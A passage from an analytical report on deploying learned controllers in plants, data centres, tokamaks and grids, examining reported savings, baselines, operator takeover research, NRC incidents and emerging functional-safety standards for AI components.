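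The staff were also working on a new model, which they hoped would keep the level within about 2% of its target, compared with 5% for the current model. They planned to return to the current model if the new one did not perform as well as they hoped. An earlier version with a long record is a useful fallback, but few plants will have one when they first use a learned controller.

### The steam saving

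Yokogawa reports that the controller cut steam consumption and the associated CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam were a quarter of the column's total, for example, total steam consumption would have fallen by 10%. Most later accounts omit the footnote, which makes the saving look larger than the companies originally claimed.

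The comparison with manual control also combines the effect of automation with the effect of learning. Any automatic controller can adjust both valves together and as often as necessary, while one of the plant's staff said that a human cannot operate two valves at the same time. Suppose a simple program that applied the operators' own rules every minute had cut steam use from 100 units to 75. A learned controller that reached 60 would then have saved 40% compared with the operators but only 20% compared with the program.

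Yokogawa could reply that no such program existed, since the plant had already tried and failed to automate the valves. That failure is evidence that the task is difficult for conventional control, but the evidence would be stronger if the companies had published which methods the engineers tried and how much effort they put into tuning them.

ENEOS chose the column because conventional control had not solved it. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, and looked for a process with a clear objective, useful data and frequent operator actions. These are sensible criteria for a first project, but the case cannot show whether a learned controller performs at least as well as the engineered logic it replaces, because these two valves had no automatic logic to replace.

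### Other plants: Kawasaki and Fadhili

ENEOS's parent group also tested a different system with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks at its refinery in Kawasaki. Process Worldwide's *Autonomous Plant Operations is Now Possible with Artificial Intelligence*, a reprinted press release, describes a butadiene extraction unit in which the AI monitored 25 factors and adjusted 12 valves for two consecutive days. Controlling 12 valves is harder than controlling two, but 48 hours without a failure would exclude only failure rates above one in 16 hours.

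The next large deployment of Yokogawa's controller was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa dates the announcement to 28 October 2025. Several coordinated FKDPP agents control acid gas removal at the plant "directly and autonomously", according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). In this process, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out.

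As in Yokkaichi, engineers trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator before connecting them to the plant's control system, whose safety functions and interlocks stayed in place. They introduced the agents in three phases, one part of the process at a time, which limits how much can go wrong at once. But each new agent changes the conditions in which the earlier ones work, so test results from the first phase may no longer apply after the third.

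Engineer Live reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and roughly 5% in electricity, as well as a large but unspecified drop in manual interventions. The article does not name the baseline, and the meaning of these percentages depends on whether the agents replaced manual settings, PID loops or an older form of advanced control. Amine and steam use also depend on how much acid gas the feed contains. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* notes that a detailed evaluation was still under way, and its results would be much more informative if they were corrected for the feed's acid gas content.

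Trade coverage sometimes makes stronger claims than the supplier does. Engineer Live describes the algorithm as working without predefined models, although the agents learned on a simulator, which is a model of the plant. The article also presents their ability to handle situations outside their training as robust enough for critical uses. Yokogawa (2025) more modestly defines the AI as able to respond to unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Neither the definition nor the article specifies the extent, so plant operators would have to determine it by testing.

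### A standard function of the control system

Yokogawa brought this kind of control into its main product line with version R7.02 of its CENTUM control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. AI functions come as standard in this version, according to the company's Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The title distinguishes "AI control", which R7.02 supports, from "AI estimation", which it includes.

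Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives a more detailed description, but software wrote the article and nobody reviewed it before publication, so its details need confirmation. According to the article, the learned controller runs as a block inside the field control station, which also runs the PID loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens. AI estimation runs on a separate station and calculates quantities such as concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows.

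If this is right, a learned controller becomes much easier to install, and operators won't need to learn a new display. But the controller and its fallback may share hardware, so a buyer should ask how the station isolates the AI block from the control loops that would have to take over.

Even with a standard function, each controller has to be validated separately, because every column or tank needs its own simulator and its own trained model. The evidence from Yokkaichi applies to the Yokkaichi model. Le Fil IA reports that over 30,000 CENTUM systems have been delivered since 1975. If only one in a hundred used the new function, the supplier could collect 300 plant-years of experience every year, but on 300 different controllers. That experience would be good evidence about the software they share but weak evidence about any one controller.

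### Cooling at Google's data centres

Google similarly moved from advice to direct control, with a large automatic system already in place. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past sensor data to predict how energy use would respond to different settings. At first, the networks produced recommendations and staff decided whether to apply them.

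The 40% in the title is the reduction in energy used for cooling. Evans and Gao also report a 15% reduction in overhead, which is all the energy that does not reach the computers. In a data centre with 12 units of overhead for every 100 units used by the computers, that saves 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the total energy. This is still a lot of money for Google, but the percentage saved depends heavily on which energy use is the denominator.

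Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the second version, which applies its own commands. Every five minutes it takes a reading of the cooling system, predicts the effect of many possible combinations of settings, and chooses the one expected to use the least energy within the safety limits. Several engineered safeguards surround it:

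- The system discards any action in which it has low confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against a list of limits written by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checks it again against its own limits.
- If the AI fails or an operator switches it off, control returns to the conventional rules that ran the cooling before.

This design has most of the elements of runtime assurance, including a working deterministic backup. But the published description contains no proof that the backup can always recover from the state the system is in when it takes over. The engineers reduced the risk by confining the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

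Savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, measured against the data centre's performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of data. This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as Evonik's steam figures. The system also kept changing, so the later results and the earlier hours of safe operation come from different versions of it.

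Two other studies with Google researchers compare learning with automatic control more directly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues had a controller learn a simple model of a server floor from a few hours of cautious exploration on the live system. The controller then adjusted fan speeds and water flow to regulate temperature and airflow more efficiently than the existing PID controllers. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with the equipment maker Trane on two commercial facilities and report energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with the existing rule-based controllers.

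These results are the most relevant for an operator who already has a working baseline. They are smaller than the 30% and 40% in the better-known announcements, but the facilities differ too much to attribute the difference to the baseline alone. Cooling also tolerates control errors relatively well, because a server floor takes minutes to warm up and the computers can reduce their load or shut down.

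### Plasma control in tokamaks

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion research. Its controllers have far less time to act than those of a chemical plant, and a mistake can end the experiment within milliseconds.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network entirely in a simulator and then tested it on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. This single controller replaced several nested control loops and held the plasma's position, current and shape. In each experiment, the conventional controller created the plasma and handed over to the network at a set time. The network then produced a range of plasma configurations, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

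TCV experiments last a few seconds at most, so even a hundred perfect ones would add up to only a few minutes of operation, although they would contain millions of commands. The result is strong evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work on real equipment at high speed, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. The network also could not simply fall back to a proven safe state, because a plasma may be unrecoverable once it becomes unstable.

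*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), lists significant drawbacks of the learned approach compared with traditional feedback control, including lower accuracy, a persistent error in the controlled quantities and long training for every new task. The integral term of a PID loop was already a standard solution to persistent error. The team improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and confirmed the improved controllers on TCV.

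In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, on a model fitted to data from earlier experiments. The learned controller sets targets for the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma, and conventional controllers carry them out. It is designed to keep the pressure high without triggering a tearing instability, which breaks up the magnetic field and can end the discharge. In the published experiments, it kept the predicted risk of instability below a chosen threshold, while a comparison discharge under conventional control became unstable.

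This comparison uses the same machine and similar conditions, which makes it better than a comparison with last year's average. But it covers only a handful of discharges, and researchers can choose which ones to show in detail. Losing a plasma is also acceptable in a research machine. In a future power reactor, a sudden loss could damage the walls, so the same success rate might be far too low.

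### A power grid in Jiangsu

Electricity networks have fewer published cases of direct control. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software installed in the control centre of the State Grid company in Jiangsu, China. Every five minutes, the software receives a snapshot of the grid and computes, in less than a second, new voltage settings meant to keep voltages within limits and reduce transmission losses.

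The reported loss reduction averages between 3 and 4%, but it was calculated from the snapshots, so it shows what the settings would have achieved if the grid model was correct. This is much closer to shadow mode than to a live trial, even though the software was installed in a real control room. Articles that call such a system "deployed" can easily mislead, so operators who read them should check whether the commands reached the equipment.

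### The cases side by side

| Case | What the learned controller commands | Engineered logic around it | Compared with | Time covered | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Two valves | Fixed limits, interlocks, shutdown; manual fallback | Manual control | 35 days, then over four years in more than one version | 40% less of the steam used to hold the level | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
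| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal, through several agents | Existing interlocks and safety functions | No named baseline | Announced October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power (preliminary) | Aramco and Yokogawa, through Engineer Live |
| Google data centres | Settings of the cooling plant | Two checks on limits; conventional rules as backup | Performance before AI control | Nine months | About 30% less energy for cooling | Google |
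| Two Trane facilities | Settings of the cooling equipment | Existing building controls | Rule-based controllers | Live experiments | About 9% and 13% less energy | Google and DeepMind researchers |
| TCV | 19 coil voltages | Conventional controller creates the plasma | Target shapes | Seconds per experiment | Network held the targets | Its developers |
| DIII-D | Heating power and plasma shape | Conventional controllers carry out the requests | Discharges without it | Seconds per experiment | Instability avoided | Its developers |
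| Jiangsu grid | Voltage settings, in calculations | Utility's existing control system | Grid without the new settings | Snapshots every five minutes | Losses 3–4% lower in the model | Its developers |

In every row, the organisations that built or bought the controller also reported the result. They know the system best, and some published in peer-reviewed journals, but suppliers have an obvious interest in good figures. Customers are also less independent than they seem, because a manager who has championed a project and won an award for it, as the Yokkaichi team did, would find it awkward to admit that it saved little.

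Every case in the table kept its interlocks, and none relied on the learned controller as the only protection, which Sakura called the project's key principle. The good safety records therefore reflect the whole system. Outsiders cannot tell how safe the controller is by itself because the companies have not published how often the limits, interlocks and operators corrected it.

### Selection and missing records

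Field results also come from selected plants. Companies tend to begin with equipment that responds slowly, has good instruments and can be returned to manual control. ENEOS described its selection openly. A controller that does well on such equipment may do much worse in a fast process with poor sensors.

Selection continues after the trials because companies are more likely to announce a saving than a disappointment. Suppose 20 plants each try a learned controller that saves nothing, and changes in weather and feed give each before-and-after comparison a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the luckiest plant will appear to save about 9%. If only that plant issues a press release, readers will think the controller works. Random error of this size could not explain a 40% cut in steam use, but it could account for much of a preliminary saving of 10–15%.

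Missing operating hours can also make the learned controller look better than it is. If operators switch it off for 3% of a 35-day trial, it is absent for about 25 hours. If those hours include all the storms, failed pumps and unusual feed, the remaining 97% covers only easy conditions. A trial report should therefore give the hours in service, the number of takeovers and the reason for each one. "Basically no intervention" is too vague to use in a calculation, since it could describe one takeover in 35 days or ten.

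### Failures and withdrawals

Published accounts of a learned controller that failed in a process plant, or that an operator tried and then removed, are rare, and none of the deployments above has one. The most candid reports describe limitations, such as the drawbacks the TCV researchers listed, or poor results in simulators, as when the timber dryer's AI supervisors missed a drifting sensor.

The lack of reported failures is hard to interpret because nobody publishes the number of attempts. Ten successful projects would be impressive out of 12 but discouraging out of 100. An accident that injured people would probably become public, but a controller that wasted steam for two months and then went back to the supplier would not.

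The public record is fuller for self-driving cars because companies have to report problems. California has required those testing on public roads to report collisions and disengagements (when a test driver takes over or the automated system gives up control). In October 2023, the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. No comparable public register covers learned controllers in chemical plants or waterworks. If the next model in Yokkaichi performs badly, the staff have said they would restore the old one. That would be a good response, but other operators might never hear about the problem.

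## Studies of operators who must take back control

Manual control was a credible fallback in Yokkaichi in 2022 because operators had set the two valves by hand until the learned controller took over. It will become less credible as those operators retire and the plant hires people who have only watched the controller set the valves.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, argues that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest, including emergencies, to operators. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept those operators in practice.

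An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After a year of only watching, an expert may be a novice again. If a tank's level swings after they take over, they can't easily tell whether a pump is faulty or their own timing is off. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

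The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The tank can go from one limit to the other in ten minutes, so its operator may have to act without this preparation.

According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms are therefore needed to detect abnormal readings, and somebody still has to notice when an alarm is broken.

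A good controller can also hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose the town draws 0.03 cubic metres a second and a pipe below the tank begins to leak, losing 0.001 cubic metres a second more each day. The PID loop speeds up the pump to compensate, and the level stays at 2.50 m for 20 days. Then the pump reaches full speed, the level starts to fall, and the operator must take over with a large leak and no spare pumping capacity. Bainbridge therefore wants the automation to watch for unusual movements in other variables, which here would include the pump's flow.

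Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes another problem that applies especially to learned controllers. Companies install automation because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge concludes that people can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If they must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even where these are less efficient. A neural network's weights don't give the operator a method they can follow.

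The appropriate response depends on how quickly a failure develops. If the plant can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable. For failures that take only seconds, she says a reliable automatic response is necessary. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the process should not be built. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. She also suggests a short period of manual control in every shift. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift would give up about 6% of the learned controller's savings.

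### Experiments in which the automation fails

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and examples from industry, and did not measure how much worse people perform after automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) measured this in a navigation task in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. An expert system, a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge, helped people with the task and then failed. Poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working out the situation to passively receiving information.

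*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a similar test. Thirty people controlled a simulated process at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

Later researchers combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The more of the task the automation does, the better people and machine perform together while it works, and the worse people perform when it fails.

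The meta-analysis measured this with rank correlations. A value of +1 means performance improved at every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse at every step. The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown (nine experiments, five of which showed a decline). Rank correlations don't measure changes in seconds or error rates, so an operator can't use the −0.34 to work out how much later somebody will stop a pump.

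The decline was much steeper, at −0.90, in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. This matters for learned controllers because they choose actions even in advisory mode. But only two of the six experiments that made this change measured performance after a breakdown, so very little evidence supports the −0.90 figure. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts.

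### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*) looked for the same trade-off in nuclear control rooms by reanalysing four older simulator studies, and mostly failed to find it.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched for moments when the operators had lost track of the plant. They used video, simulator logs, interviews, measures of awareness and performance, and a button that a process expert pressed when a crew seemed lost. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

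Two experiments from 2002 varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient, and the researchers detected no change in situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. It is unclear who the participants were, because one slide describes them as mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures, while another lists licensed operators.

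The second experiment compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation, using licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. Response time and task performance did not change measurably. Situation awareness improved with more automation, though the result was of borderline significance (p = 0.05). The operators' own ratings showed the opposite trend, consistent with the lumberjack effect.

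Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) appear to have later published this experiment as a test of the effect, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also reports encouraging results from a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

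### Why the results may differ

Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in the nuclear experiment never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working and could easily have helped operators deal with it. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to crash the aid or make it recommend a wrong step.

They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The experiment was also small, with eight crews in each condition. Suppose more automation slows crews by 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds between crews. With eight crews, the measured average would have to reach about 33 seconds to be statistically significant, so the experiment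 would usually miss a 20-second effect, even though the tank's level can move 10 cm in that time.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory results carry over to plants at all. In their reply to another researcher, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind. Their fourth study supports a narrower version of this argument. Three experts had sorted six nuclear scenarios by level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the interlocks, controllers and operators had done. They could produce almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. If specialists can't agree on which scenario is more automated, a correlation with the degree of automation doesn't mean much for a real plant.

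There is as little evidence about professionals as there is for the steep decline. Jamieson and Skraaning list six experiments with professionals or realistic simulators, but only two have a result for performance after a failure. Neither shows an effect, and one of them is the experiment with the uncertain participants. More recently, Skraaning and Jamieson have used airline accidents to work out what should count as an automation failure. To compare students and experts, researchers for the NRC ran three large experiments with novices on control-room tasks and then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator.

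A licensed crew probably copes better than a student working alone, since its members train for faults and can correct each other. This helps nuclear plants more than a waterworks with one operator on the night shift. Short experiments also can't settle Bainbridge's claim about skill, because skills fade over months or years of monitoring without manual control.

The navigation and nuclear procedure studies did not use trained controllers, which may be harder for operators to judge, as the operators' nervous phone calls during the Yokkaichi trial suggest. Showing operators more of what the automation is doing might help, but Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits only for automation of individual components. A further experiment, with automation that carried out steps of a procedure, did not reproduce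 them. A network that controls one pump is closer to component automation, and an AI agent that runs a start-up is closer to procedure automation.

### Arkansas Nuclear One, April 2010

A transfer of control can fail even when the automation works as designed. A draft NRC notice that Beaulieu (2010) circulated in *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event* describes such a case at Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One.

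On 25 April 2010, after a refuelling outage, the reactor was holding at about 20% power according to a heat balance, which calculates power from the heat produced. The neutron instruments showed about 30%, so technicians were going to adjust them. Because the control system used those instruments to position the control rods, the procedure required an operator to put rod control in manual first.

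A technician said they were ready to place the control system in manual. The operator answered that it was already in manual, and nobody switched it. When the technicians made the adjustment, the reading presumably fell and the control system responded as though the reactor had lost power. It withdrew the rods for about 38 seconds, until the reactor shut down automatically on high power and high coolant pressure. The operators did not have time to finish diagnosing the problem.

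Mascherona and colleagues cite this event as a transfer that was "not duly completed" and led to excessive power within about 40 seconds. The draft supports the timing, but the transfer had not begun, because rod control stayed in automatic throughout. The instruments showed 49.55% at the shutdown, but technicians were changing them at the time, so the reading is a poor guide to the true power. The NRC issued the final notice on 31 January 2011, according to its list of *Information Notices*.

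More practice in manual control would not have helped, because the operator believed the system was already in manual. The causes listed in the draft are the failure to follow the procedure, the miscommunication, the lack of a briefing and weak supervision. Checking the mode indicator before the adjustment would probably have been enough. The automatic shutdown limited the consequences, as a separate protection system should.

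### How a takeover can fail

Mascherona and colleagues looked for such failures systematically using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers draw the control loop, list the actions each controller can take, and ask when each action, or its absence, would be dangerous. They applied it to reactors under shared or supervised control, levels 3 and 4 on their scale. Their list covers transfers of control in both directions. The examples here apply it to the water tank.

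| Failure | Example in the tank | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requests the takeover | The demand meter fails and the learned controller raises no alert | Faults that the controller may not recognise |
| The request comes too late | The alert sounds at 3.88 m with the pump at full speed | Measuring the time left at each alert |
| The takeover is incomplete | The operator sets a pump speed, but the controller is still in automatic and changes it back | Checking the actual mode after every transfer |
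| The person is not ready | An operator back from a break stops the pump when the level is already low | Recording whether the first action is correct |
| The person takes over needlessly | The operator switches off a sound controller during a difficult surge in demand | Counting takeovers without a fault |
| The machine fails to step in | The operator falls ill during manual control and no controller takes over | A drill in which the operator deliberately does nothing |

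The causes can lie in the machine, the person or the display between them. A sensor may send wrong data, or the training data may not cover the situation. People may trust the automation too much or too little, or be distracted. A dashboard may be switched off or out of sight. The NRC draft illustrates this last cause with a 2008 event at River Bend Station, where an operator read out the wrong target position and withdrew six control rods too far. A second operator was there to check him but could not easily see the plan, which lay on the first operator's lap.

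Mascherona and colleagues make acceptable takeover risk a condition for moving up to these levels. They call it the key criterion but allow that there may be others. The list is useful for designing tests, but the paper reports no experiment and doesn't estimate how often any of these failures occurs. They call the takeover phase "highly risky" and cite a paper by Baum, but its title uses "takeover" in a different sense, to mean a catastrophe caused by large language models taking over.

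The claim is still reasonable where a person is the only fallback. If a backup controller takes over automatically, the urgent part of the risk is in the switch to that controller, and the operator has more time to deal with what follows. Mascherona and colleagues suggest an automated reactor start-up as the first real case to study.

### What validation has to measure

An operator succeeds as a fallback if they take the correct action before it is too late. Validation therefore has to compare warning time with time to correct action. Both start at the alert. Warning time ends at the last moment when the correct action would still work, and time to correct action ends when the operator has taken it.

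For the tank's upper limit, the sensor error and the stopping pump together take up 7 cm, so the last useful reading is 3.93 m. With the level rising at 5 mm a second, an alert at a reading of r metres gives a warning time of

W = (3.93 − r) / 0.005 seconds

An alert at 3.03 m gives three minutes of warning. An alert at 3.88 m, where the simple runtime monitor switches to the backup, gives ten seconds, which is enough for a computer but far too little for a person. Engineers should measure the warning time for each type of fault, because some faults may trigger no alert.

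The average time operators need to take the correct action can be misleading. If 19 takeovers out of 20 take one minute and the other takes six, the average is 75 seconds, well within a three-minute warning, but one takeover in 20 still fails. The share of takeovers that finish in time, reported along with the slowest cases, is a better measure. A wrong action should count as a failure, even if it is quick.

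It also helps to record when the operator noticed the problem. In *Non-Concurrence Process*, an objection from inside the NRC, Criscione discussed another event from the draft notice. At the Callaway plant in 2003, operators inserted the control rods almost two hours after the chain reaction had begun to die out. Criscione wanted the notice to establish when they had realised the reaction was dying out, but NRC staff replied that the operators' actions were relevant and their thoughts were not. That may be sensible for a notice to other plants, but a drill should time noticing and acting separately, because late noticing calls for a better alarm, while slow action after noticing calls for a simpler procedure or more practice.

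Drills need to be unannounced, since an announced one tests a person who is already alert. The best time is probably late in a quiet shift. On the live tank, engineers could make the learned controller pump slightly too much, with the runtime monitor set to step in if the operator does nothing. They should also stage plant faults while the controller works normally, because the nuclear experiments suggest that plant faults and controller faults may affect people differently.

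The number of drills matters as much as their realism. The earlier estimate of one overflow in 100 years assumed that the operator catches nine errors out of ten. To support that assumption with 95% confidence, the plant needs 29 independent drills without a miss. After only ten drills without a miss, the operator might still miss as many as 26% of errors at the same confidence level, which would mean an overflow about once in 39 years. If six operators share the 29 drills, the result describes their average, and one of them could still rarely catch an error.

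A single plant would need almost two and a half years to complete 29 monthly drills. Running them more often would give an answer sooner, but operators would start to expect them. Bainbridge also warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators lose trust in it. Engineers could hold most of the drills on a simulator and tell operators straight after each live one that the fault was staged. Engineers also have to repeat the drills over the years, because operators who did well soon after the learned controller was installed may have lost the skill by the time they need it.

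## Defining a minimal viable autonomous system

The term "minimal viable autonomous system" has no settled definition. Engineers have used similar phrases to mean either the least automation that completes a task or a piece of a design small enough to certify. A workable definition for a plant is the smallest set of functions, limits and fallbacks that lets a system do one useful task without continuous human control. A smaller system is easier to validate because engineers have fewer functions to test.

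### Three readings of the term

*Minimum Viable Autonomy*, an essay on robotics, traces the phrase to a 2020 magazine article about an autonomous cargo aircraft, where it meant dividing the problem into "bite-sized chunks that you can push through the certification process". The essay first defines it as the minimum autonomous functionality a system needs to perform a task, then revises this to the minimum autonomous capability it needs to complete its mission "effectively and reliably".

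The revision matters even for the water tank. A switch that starts the pump at 2 m and stops it at 3 m would satisfy the first definition, but at a demand of 0.03 cubic metres a second it would start the pump about 100 times a day. If that wears the pump out, the switch fails the revised definition. The author gives no measure of reliability and says the idea still needs empirical validation. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether reliability belongs to each machine or to the wider system. For the tank, it should belong to the system, because a learned controller that errs once a month may be acceptable with a good monitor and backup but not without them.

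*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, by Antsaklis, defines autonomy by goals instead of functions. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G and a set of uncertainties U if it can achieve every goal in G without outside intervention, whatever happens within U. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" to "optimal", which is too vague without a stated criterion and constraints. For the tank, G might contain one goal, keeping the level between 1.00 and 4.00 m. U might contain any demand from zero to 0.05 cubic metres a second and a sensor error of up to 2 cm. The PID loop achieves this goal, so the tank is autonomous in this sense, though Antsaklis assigns fixed feedback loops a low degree of autonomy.

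U cannot include the burst main from the earlier example, because this pump could not handle it under any controller. A specification has to exclude such events explicitly and name the people who deal with them.

Antsaklis also proposes a formula for the level of autonomy L:

L = (measure of G) × (measure of U)

The result depends on how we measure the two sets. Suppose we multiply the number of goals by the range of demand in U. A PID loop with one goal and a demand range of 0.05 scores 0.05. A learned controller that also saves electricity has two goals, but if it works only up to a demand of 0.025, it gets the same score. The learned controller needs a fallback whenever demand exceeds half the pump's capacity and the PID loop does not, so the two sets are more useful as a checklist than as a number.

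Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for "bounded autonomy" in critical infrastructure. In their view, AI can handle variation that resembles its training data but may become unpredictable when failures cascade or a crisis takes an unfamiliar form. They describe four modes of human oversight:

- The machine acts without routine human involvement, within fixed safety limits.
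- The machine acts while a person supervises and can override it.
- The machine cannot act until a person approves.
- People set the goals, limits and rules for escalation, and the machine works within them.

A plant may use several modes at once. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval in waterworks where a robot's intervention affects safety or continuity of service. Every pump command affects the town's supply, but nobody can approve 8,640 commands a day. Sharma and Pursiainen also list response time among the criteria, so a sensible reading for the tank is that the machine sets the pump's flow, a person approves a restart after a serious fault, and management sets the limits. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment comparing the modes.

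| Reading | Included for the tank | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Least function for the task | A switch that starts and stops the pump | Who takes over when it fails |
| Goals under uncertainties | The PID loop, with a list of the demands and sensor errors it can handle | Who is responsible for anything outside the list |
| Bounded autonomy | A controller with fixed limits, a human override and managers who set the rules | How wide the limits may be and how much evidence they need |

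None of these readings requires a learned controller. An operator who wants one should first name a goal that the baseline does not achieve, such as lower electricity use.

### Guidance and law

No regulator has defined the smallest acceptable system for a plant like this, but existing guidance covers several of its parts. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends thresholds for returning to conventional control and an order for testing. It advises operators to start on test equipment, where simple models allow quick repetition, and then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, before testing on the live plant.

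The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. The guidance is voluntary, so running a tank unattended would not violate it. But the operator would be going further than the agencies advise and should be able to explain why a person is unnecessary.

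As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the legally binding EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" in the operation of a water supply, meaning a component whose failure may endanger health, safety or property. The Act allows fully automated operation, but it requires high-risk systems to have a design that people can oversee, including, where relevant, built-in limits that the AI cannot override.

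Sharma and Pursiainen also draw on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of AI systems. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. For the tank, a person has less than five minutes to intervene in the worst case, so a design that relies only on an operator at home fails this condition.

### Functional-safety standards for learned components

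The 2010 edition of the general safety standard, IEC 61508, is still current. The final vote on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's listing for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still showed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

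The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and sorts software into technology classes. Roughly, engineers can check class I software with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has adequate methods for class III. In a 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC applies the standard to class I, and to class II only together with further requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft has no similar provision for class III, though the wording may have changed before the final vote.

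A network that receives only the tank's current level might belong to class I, because an engineer can check every output. One that receives the last ten levels would probably fall under the additional requirements.

Those requirements, which will appear in Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, are not finished. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The series will succeed ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which describes risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. Until the requirements are finished, an operator who wants to replace the tank's float switch with a neural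 network can consult TR 5469.

### A controller outside the safety function

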